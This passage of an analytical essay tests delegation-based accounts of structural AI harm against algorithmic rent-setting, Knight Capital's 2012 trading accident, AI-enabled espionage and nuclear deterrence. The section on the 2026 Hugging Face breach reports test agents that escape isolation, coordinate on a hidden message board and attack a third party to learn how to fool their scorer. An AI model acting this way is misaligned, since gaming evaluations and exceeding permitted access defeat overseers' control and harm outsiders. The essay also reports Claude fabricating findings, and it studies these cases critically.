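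Judges have also disagreed about which rule to apply in such cases. The "per se" rule makes price fixing illegal whatever its effects, while the more lenient "rule of reason" requires a court to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court in the tenants' case chose the rule of reason, partly because landlords had begun using the software at different times, had not communicated directly and had not delegated their pricing completely. Incomplete delegation makes the landlords look less like a cartel, but a manager who reads and approves each recommendation is, if anything, more to blame for the rent than one who leaves everything to the program.

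### Separate programs and new laws

The main American law against price fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies only to agreements. RealPage's customers all signed contracts with the company and gave it data, so prosecutors could argue that there was an agreement. Petrol stations whose separate programs learn to keep prices high share no contract or data. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", so drivers could overpay by as much as tenants whose landlords used RealPage and have nobody to sue.

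McQuade (2025) argues that antitrust law doesn't deal adequately even with RealPage's scheme, and that new laws should target its essential features without burdening the rest of the software. San Francisco had already banned landlords in 2024 from setting rents with software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. In October 2025, New York became the first state with a ban. Its law forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly following the recommendations of software that combines data from several owners to coordinate rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing others to adopt the prices that such an algorithm recommends.

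All three laws are about something that competitors share. If each landlord in a city bought a separate learning program and fed it only that landlord's own records and public listings, the programs might still arrive at high rents, and these laws would probably not apply.

### Whether the culprit depends on the law

The Justice Department's evidence in the RealPage case suggests that people knew what the software was for. Landlords and RealPage spoke of a rising tide that lifts all ships, and one landlord, quoted in the department's announcement of the suit, praised the use of other subscribers' data and added, "That's classic price fixing". If these quotations are representative, the companies intended, or at least expected, to raise rents together, and they would bear some blame even if doing so were legal.

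RealPage also had more control than anyone has when each seller runs a separate program. It designed the system, held the data and, by the Justice Department's estimate, had about 80% of the market. It could have removed much of the danger by changing one product, which is roughly what the settlement requires. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the harm was therefore less structural than the harm at the petrol stations. A defender of the structural view could answer that another supplier would have offered the same service because landlords wanted it, and that the Justice Department itself alleged that rivals could not compete with RealPage without collecting similar data. This argument may well be right, but pressure on RealPage does not show that it was blameless.

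The delegation grid doesn't show this because it covers the number of landlords and systems but not the supplier. In a multi/single case, the company that runs the single system is often the obvious one to hold responsible. The grid also does little to explain the harm because, if Calder-Wang and Kim are right, RealPage's software served its principals well at their customers' expense, as the petrol stations' programs did.

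Where sellers use separate programs, the law has much more influence on whether anyone is to blame. A legislature could require that, before using a program, landlords test whether it learns to keep rents high. A landlord who skipped the test would then be negligent, even if they had acted in good faith. Tenants would pay the same rent as before, but the landlord would now be to blame for the harm. A law that only required landlords to refund the excess would make them liable but not blameworthy.

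So whether there is a culprit depends partly on what people knew and did, and partly on what the law expects them to find out. This is a problem for any account that identifies structural harms by their lack of a culprit, because the same rents could drop out of the category when a new law took effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test avoids this problem because it depends on whether changing one actor would reduce the risk, and a new duty of care affects that only if people change what they do.

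## Accidents: Knight Capital in 2012 and the Hugging Face breach in 2026

The landlords who used RealPage's software got roughly what they wanted from it, but in an accident the principal does not. The delegation account describes an accident as one principal losing command of its own system, with effects that spread through systems belonging to other people. In 2012, software at the stockbroker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes trading billions of dollars' worth of shares that the firm did not want to trade. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both accidents began with a single principal, but many of the people affected had delegated nothing to the systems that went wrong.

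### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

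Power Peg had counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in its software, but left Power Peg on its servers and never tested it again. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August, and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers during the update, and nobody checked the work.

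On 1 August the seven updated servers handled orders correctly, but the same setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. Suppose a customer wanted 500 shares and the server bought 100 at a time. Five purchases would complete the order, but the server would keep buying for as long as it was running. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

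SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million, or around $10 million per minute of trading. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

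Other traders' systems could not detect that a broken router had sent these orders, so they traded with Knight as they would with anyone else. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did over half the trading. Some people got worse prices than they would have otherwise and some got better ones, so much of Knight's loss presumably went to its counterparties. The SEC reported the price changes but not how individual programs reacted. These programs may have made the swings larger, as automated selling did in the flash crash, or smaller, by trading against Knight.

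### Comprehension, instruction and control

Knight's errors can be classified fairly well as failures of Critch and Krueger's three abilities. Missing a server was a failure of instruction, because the same setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

After 2005, nobody at Knight knew what Power Peg would do if it ran. Staff had a chance to notice the problem on the morning of the accident, when an internal system sent them 97 emails between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

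Knight's controls failed once trading began. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, and Knight ended up with positions more than 3,000 times that size. The limit was not connected to the router, and the screen that staff used to monitor risk did not display it. Senior employees saw the account growing as soon as the market opened but could not quickly tell why. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so orders sent to those servers began to start Power Peg too.

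Critch and Krueger expected comprehension to help with control, and the technicians' mistake shows what can happen without it. But the crudest form of control, disconnecting the router from the market, would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the cause. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do that.

Incentives explain little of Knight's accident. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the update, which would have cost Knight almost nothing, could have prevented it. The $12 million fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the prospect of a fine can't have given Knight much more reason to be careful. Competition may have encouraged Knight to be ready for the first day of the exchange's new program, but Knight began installing the code five days early, which left time to check eight servers.

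Habit seems a better explanation. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. The firm changed the system responsible but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

There was still an externality, since a broker has less reason to protect other traders than to protect itself. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control risks to other market participants as well as to their own finances. Knight broke that rule, but in this case its own interest should have been enough reason to control the risks.

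### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent software with a known weakness and asks the agent to exploit it. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart from one another and off the internet. It also switched off some of the safeguards used in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Some of the agents got out of the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

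OpenAI let two outside groups investigate: METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

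This makes the breach a single/multi case, with OpenAI as the one principal. OpenAI had delegated a separate task to each agent and told it to use only the weakness named in that task. Unlike at Knight, these instructions reached the agents. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, the models discussed the restriction at length and looked for ways around it.

In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they expected the scorer to check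 how they had got them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues there about how to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a check on how answers were produced.

Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

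The evidence about these motives is weaker than the evidence about how many agents took part. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the material. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents and could not rule out that it had misled them.

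Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI later added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and a private file from a user's account. They had also used credentials already exposed on the internet to get into accounts on four other online services. The owners of these accounts, like Hugging Face, were third parties.

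The agents cooperated well. One agent, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that the rest could learn from the results. METR thinks the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone, though it says some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

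Each of OpenAI's agents was already failing to act as OpenAI wanted, and cooperation between them made that control failure more dangerous, much as cooperation between pricing programs makes them more harmful to buyers. A principal with many systems might instead expect to worry about them getting in each other's way. OpenAI believes the cooperation grew out of training in which agents benefited from working together through an approved tool.

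### Two months of warnings

OpenAI began having trouble understanding its agents in May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file, and more notes followed. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

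After an outage in early July, OpenAI shut down the software the agents had been misusing and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Like Knight after its loss in 2011, OpenAI fixed the fault it had found without dealing with the wider weakness.

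These events also make it less clear that OpenAI was united enough to count as a single principal. In early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other employees had seen agents using one. OpenAI can still be treated as one actor when assigning blame, because the company is responsible for passing on such information. But the cause of the breach has something in common with that of the appointment nobody paid for at Critch's clinic, where several people each held part of the information.

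The agents' speed made the lack of control worse. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator powers over several groups of machines. Hugging Face had cut them off by 13 July. OpenAI, the principal, began to stop its ExploitGym runs about a week later, only after an alert on 19 July. The next day it realised that its own agents were probably behind the breach.

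### One accident and the level of risk

Google DeepMind's short definition of structural risk excludes harms that a change to one person or one system would have prevented. It clearly excludes the Knight Capital accident, which the technician could have prevented by copying the code to the eighth server.

The breach probably fails it too. OpenAI could have kept the tests off in July until it understood what the agents had been doing. Better safeguards might also have been enough. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task, though the company reported this figure itself, after the breach. OpenAI had left those protections out to measure the models' full abilities, so it would have needed stronger isolation or closer monitoring to run the same test safely.

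Under Google DeepMind's four risk categories, Knight's trading was a mistake, while the breach was misalignment because the agents knew they were going beyond their instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both events would be accidents under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's older categories.

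Their test of whether an event is structural can give a different answer because it concerns the level of risk. Suppose that 20 firms each have an independent 5% chance per year of an accident that spreads to other people. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Preventing every accident at one firm would reduce that chance only to 62%. A barrier that stopped half of all accidents from spreading would reduce it to 40%.

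Some evidence suggests that other firms shared these weaknesses. The SEC mentions recent cases against three stock exchanges over faults in their systems or procedures, and METR notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other AI companies' agents. The danger was therefore partly structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, even though each accident began with one firm.

The line is harder to draw when we ask how much harm an accident did, because that depends on systems with other owners. Knight's orders could move prices only because exchanges accepted them and other traders dealt with them. OpenAI's agents relied on credentials that users had left exposed and on flaws in other companies' software. Each of these owners could have reduced the damage or closed one route, but hundreds of agents were searching for days and might well have found another.

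Even safeguards that worked as their makers intended hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then used a model running on its own computers to reconstruct the attack within hours. If it had been unable to find a substitute during an attack, the filters could have given the agents more time.

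Delegation explains how the Knight accident began, and incentives help explain why the people who could see its effects did not end it. The other traders' programs served their owners well, and some of those owners must have profited from Knight's mistake. That counts against calling the accident a multi/multi failure, though a defender of the delegation account could classify both accidents that way by counting everyone whose systems passed the harm on. It could have helped if another firm's program had checked with Knight whether it really wanted all those shares, but a trader selling to Knight at a good price had no reason to check.

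### The word "accident"

Calling such events accidents can sound like an excuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger objects that the word absolves people who develop and release a technology when they should have known better. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests that they intended harm. In the comments, Steven Byrnes asked for some way to distinguish a catastrophe that an AI system's operators wanted from one they did not. Krueger answered that "A known side-effect is not an accident." On this view, if a company releases a product that it expects to hurt people, the resulting harm is not an accident.

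Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, replied to the post in a separate thread. He thought that calling a product's failure an accident doesn't excuse the company. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded more like an excuse to him, because it suggests that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation did wrong. He agreed that outside product releases, "accident" suggests that nobody is to blame.

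Krueger called this a good point. He still thought "structural" was often the more accurate word, but he could see a rhetorical case against using it. He worried that without the word, people would think developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives for developers to be less careful.

Knight's case supports Shah's view. The trading was an accident in the ordinary sense, and the SEC still held the firm responsible. Krueger's rule doesn't apply, since nobody at Knight seems to have known that the old code would run. The firm was negligent because it had not checked whether the code could run.

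The rule is harder to apply to OpenAI, because the answer depends on what someone must have known. By the end of June, some employees knew that agents could communicate without permission and get onto the internet. Nothing in the company's report suggests that anyone expected the agents to attack another business. If knowing about the escapes is enough, OpenAI took a known risk, which a lawyer might call recklessness; otherwise, negligence is the more likely charge. Either way, the breach has a plausible culprit, so it isn't one of the culprit-free harms that the delegation account is supposed to explain.

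OpenAI's plan to prevent another breach covers tighter security, monitoring, model training and incident response, all ways for a developer to be more careful. Krueger's worry about incentives still applies to this plan. OpenAI said in its July statement that its first new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and a competitor without such controls would not be slowed down this way.

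## Misuse: the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were disobeying OpenAI. Ten months earlier, hackers had used another company's AI in a spying campaign, and it mostly did what they asked. The delegation account has trouble explaining this kind of misuse, because the hackers were the principal and got most of what they wanted, while other people suffered the harm.

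### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a group it labelled GTG-1002 and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". Over ten days, the company banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations.

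Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six decisions in each hacking campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes, about 1% to 14% of the total working time.

These figures leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* (CyberScoop) that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the attacks would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

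Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic gave no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the time saved went into checking. Anthropic's own summary first misstated the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

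Outside experts complained mainly about the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender called the claims "bold, speculative" in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to intervene.

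Some critics suspected an attempt to influence regulation. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Anthropic's report did not explain how the company had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out, and a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence". Klein later said that the operation resembled earlier Chinese ones, that its targets would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and that the hackers kept office hours and took a Chinese holiday off. This is suggestive, but outsiders can't check most of it.

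The criticism gives good reason to doubt how new and autonomous the campaign was, but less reason to doubt that someone used Claude to attack these organisations, since Anthropic could see the requests itself. The company included indicators of compromise when it published more cases in September 2026, and Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded.

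### Misuse as successful delegation

The hackers had all three abilities that Critch and Krueger think delegation requires. They understood Claude well enough to build software around it, they could tell it what to do, and they kept control by approving each major step. Claude's false claims were a control failure, but they presumably helped the targets by wasting the hackers' time, and Claude would have done more harm if it had served the hackers perfectly.

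That harm fell on third parties who, like the buyers in the pricing game, had delegated nothing, and the delegation grid has no place for them. The hackers were presumably united enough to count as one principal, and they ran many copies of Claude, so the campaign was single/multi (or single/single, if the copies count as one system). A security firm that used the same model and software to test a client's network with the client's permission would belong in the same cell. The client would have agreed to the test and would use the results to repair its network, but the grid covers only how many principals delegate and to how many systems.

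The grid also doesn't record what the principal intended, which can be hard to establish even for someone who can read the requests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked some research related to biological weapons. It wrote of the working scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm", according to The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026). In another case, a contractor for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design software for gathering intelligence. Anthropic counted this as misuse, though the authorities would probably have called it ordinary security work.

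Incentives explain more about this campaign than poor delegation does. If AI lets one operator do the work of ten, an attack worth two people's wages but not ten people's becomes worthwhile. Attackers still have to build the software, but they can then use it against many targets. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. The company chose its most notable cases, so they show how varied the attackers are but not how common such attacks have become.

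The campaign had an obvious culprit and fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of misuse. But stopping this group evidently left much of the danger in place, so the level of risk was partly structural.

### The developer as a second principal

A defender of the delegation account could answer that Anthropic was also Claude's principal, since it trains Claude to refuse harmful work and forbids such work in its usage policy. If so, and if all the copies of Claude count as one system, the campaign was a failure of multi/single delegation, because Anthropic and the hackers wanted incompatible things from Claude and it did what the hackers wanted.

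Critch and Russell (2023) offer some support for this in *TASRA*, their taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. Under the heading of multi/single delegation, they write that any plan for making an AI system benefit society has to allow for "a game with at least four players": the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society.

Counting the developer explains in what sense the delegation failed, and it distinguishes the hackers from the security firm, as long as the developer's rules allow authorised tests. It also draws attention to Anthropic, which could see requests aimed at many targets and close the accounts, while each target could see only the attack on itself. In a study of 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic said it had banned them for violating its usage policy.

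However, this answer works only if the developer and the attacker are different parties who want different things. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have done better to build its own model than to use a closely watched American one. If the group had done that and stolen the same data, the developer and the user would have been the same principal, and the system would have obeyed it. The victims would have been no better off, even though no delegation had failed.

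The developer's rules are also a poor guide to what is wrong with an attack. If Anthropic's policy allowed spying on behalf of one friendly government, the same break-in would satisfy both principals. A user can also break the rules in a way that mainly harms the developer. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, sent it almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of passing off Claude's answers as their own models' work while using the data to improve those models. This may have violated the privacy of some of Moonshot's customers, but much of the complaint is commercial. On the second-principal view, Moonshot's alleged conduct is the same kind of failure as the espionage.

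Treating AI misuse as disobedience to the developer puts the breach of the developer's terms first and leaves out the victim. Someone who drives a rented van to a burglary also breaks the rental company's terms, and the company may well have a duty to check its customers. But that breach isn't what makes the burglary wrong, and the householder has lost more than the company has.

Treating the hackers as a principal also means counting their interests. Sourbut and colleagues measure loss by the average welfare of the principals, so if the hackers and Anthropic are the two principals, the hackers' gain from a successful theft adds to welfare and the victim's loss is left out. Making the victim a third principal would fix this, but it stretches the word in the same way as calling overcharged buyers stakeholders.

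### Sorting harms by accountability and intent

Critch and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, do include intent in their taxonomy of harms that AI technology causes "at a societal scale". Like the fault trees that safety engineers use, the taxonomy uses a series of yes-or-no questions to place every such harm in one of six types, with the first "no" determining the type.

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
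|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to test its filter, and the collection leaks |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious and distrustful |
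| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system despite employees' warnings that it may harm users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Someone makes delivery drones carry explosives |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm belongs to Type 6, state weaponization, such as mass killing by military drones.

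The 2025 campaign may not belong in the tree. Critch and Russell count harm to individuals and groups as societal "when sufficiently widespread", and a handful of break-ins may not be enough. If the campaign does qualify, its type depends on who the creators are. The hackers created the software that directed the attacks, and they meant to harm their targets. If they also expected a major impact, the campaign was state weaponization if they worked for a state, as Anthropic concluded, and Type 5 if they were criminals working for themselves. Outsiders found the hackers' identity the hardest part of Anthropic's account to check.

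If Anthropic is the creator, the tree leads instead to Type 4, because the company expects its models to have a major impact and warns that their risks will grow, but does not intend harm. Type 4's label of indifference fits badly, since Anthropic looked for the misuse, stopped it and told the victims. The tree has no separate type for a developer that foresees a harm, tries to prevent it and releases the product anyway. Still, Type 4 leads to the right question, which Anthropic also asked itself: why keep releasing models that people can misuse like this? Anthropic answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence.

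The hackers assembled the attack on purpose, so responsibility for it was not diffuse, although one could even argue for Type 1 because they combined Anthropic's model with their own software and freely available tools that other people had written.

Type 1 in the taxonomy comes closest to the idea of a harm without a culprit, and it separates cases that the grid puts together. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people. Employers use it to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. Police use the algorithm too, and because unemployment predicts theft, they investigate and arrest more unemployed people. The algorithm learns from the arrests and rates the same people as still more likely to be arrested, which makes it even harder for them to find a job.

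This story is multi/single, like the RealPage case, because many principals rely on one system. But RealPage ran its software and could change it, while the scientists had given theirs away, and no employer or police force could end the cycle alone. Critch and Russell's first question separates the two cases because it is about who is accountable, which the number of principals and systems doesn't determine.

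Type 1 is less specific about why the harm happens. Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out, so it covers whatever lacks a unified creator. They explain it through incentives, comparing it to a "tragedy of the commons", in which each person gains by overusing a shared resource. They discuss multi/multi delegation under Type 3, and warn there that many systems, or teams of people and systems, can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma. So even Critch, who had helped devise the grid three years earlier, did not use multi/multi delegation to define harms for which no one in particular is responsible.

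Their first question also treats a company as a unified group, although responsibility can get lost inside one, as it partly did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of nine conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for harm from AI, includes this dilution of responsibility among teams and levels of management. It also includes blame deflection, in which people shift accountability to others, so a harm may seem to have no culprit because those responsible made it look that way.

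## Nuclear deterrence: harm from AI to which nothing was delegated

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if people made every decision about nuclear weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave this as their first example of how AI can change the situation in which people decide. If AI helped countries find each other's hidden missiles and submarines, even a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. They noted that the fighting that followed "might not directly involve AI systems at all". The strong form of the delegation claim is about structural harm in general, so it has to explain this case too.

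### Second-strike forces

A country can deter a nuclear attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning it could still do unacceptable damage after being attacked. When two rivals both have this capability, an attack by either would be suicidal. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive, so countries put missiles in hardened silos or hide them at sea. The United States has land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, while Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also move missiles between hiding places on large trucks.

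In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of the enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks through which leaders order retaliation, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. AI might help with any of these. But missile defences face decoys that cost less than the interceptors, and cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire back if an attack has destroyed the country.

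The search for hidden weapons is the best test of the delegation claim, because AI would only be giving people information.

### The search for trucks and submarines

Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals probably already give the United States more data than its analysts can review. China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so there are pictures for training a machine-learning system to recognize them. Such a system could pick out likely sightings much faster than people can.

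The speed of analysis matters because the trucks keep moving. If a truck can drive at 40 km/h in any direction, then an hour after a sighting it could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If the analysis takes only six minutes, the area is about 50 square kilometres. In most unclassified models, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so it doesn't need to know exactly where the truck is. The defender can respond by driving the trucks faster, since doubling a truck's speed makes the area four times as large.

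Submarines are harder to find. Radar hardly works under water, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI might help find them by combining faint signals, such as sound, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and a slight surface wake that satellite radar can detect.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI that processes the sounds picked up by passive sonar improved detection, and that the improvement was incremental.

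Stefanick (2025) explains one of the limits in *Undersea nuclear forces*. A detector that misses fewer submarines usually raises more false alarms. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into 100,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine. A detector that is right 99% of the time will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 1,000 empty patches. Stefanick adds that passive sonar seems to be losing range despite better processing, because submarines have become quieter. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculates that ocean warming is also shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it covers.

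Stefanick also expects new sensors to protect missile submarines more than threaten them, since a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near home than in distant waters. Britain's planned Atlantic Net is meant to help protect the country's nuclear deterrent as well as its underwater cables. According to SlashGear's *$120M 'Atlantic Net' Will Hunt Russian Submarines That Could Attack Underwater Cables*, underwater drones will record sounds in the North Atlantic, AI will sort them and naval staff will analyse the results.

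However, some countries' submarines are easier to find than others. Winter-Levy said that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Cote (2019) called the recurrent fear of transparent oceans unfounded "at least from a US perspective".

The main argument for expecting a faster change is that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, as *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) claims. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford huge numbers of radar satellites, lasers that detect submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow them. This partly answers Stefanick, because with more sensors each one has less ocean to search. But Pimpale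 infers the savings mainly from the share of aerospace companies' spending that goes on office and engineering work, and assumes AI could do most of that work. The drones would also need to last for months in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

Missile trucks are probably in more danger than submarines, but they are still hard to destroy. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, found that cheap countermeasures could defeat radar satellites. Lalwani's examples of such measures include nets over roads and dummy launchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could also make military deception more effective and so act as a "fog of war machine".

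The 2026 war with Iran was a recent, non-nuclear test of how well missile launchers can be hidden. The Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks, but i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* reported that many may have been decoys. American intelligence later estimated that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers, according to Ynet's *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers*, though the White House rejected this picture of Iran's strength. These reports don't mention AI, and nuclear warheads would have destroyed launchers over a much wider area than conventional bombs. But a disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy almost every target within minutes or hours, so Iran's experience should discourage anyone planning one.

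### The decision to strike first

Suppose a government in a crisis can either wait or attack. It loses nothing if there is peace and 100 if the enemy strikes first. If it strikes first itself, it loses 90, because the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons. If the government thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, its average loss from waiting is 100p, so it strikes only if p is above 90%.

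If better targeting reduces the loss from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 30%. A government that thought an attack 50% likely would previously have waited but would now strike, even though it values peace no less and is no more afraid than before.

An attacker's expected loss from striking first falls slowly and then steeply as detection improves. Suppose the enemy's second strike depends on ten submarines. The attacker loses 10 if it destroys them all and 90 if even one survives, since a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The table assumes that the attacker finds each submarine independently and destroys every one it finds.

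| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Average cost of striking first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 90 |
| 90% | 35% | 62 |
| 97% | 74% | 31 |

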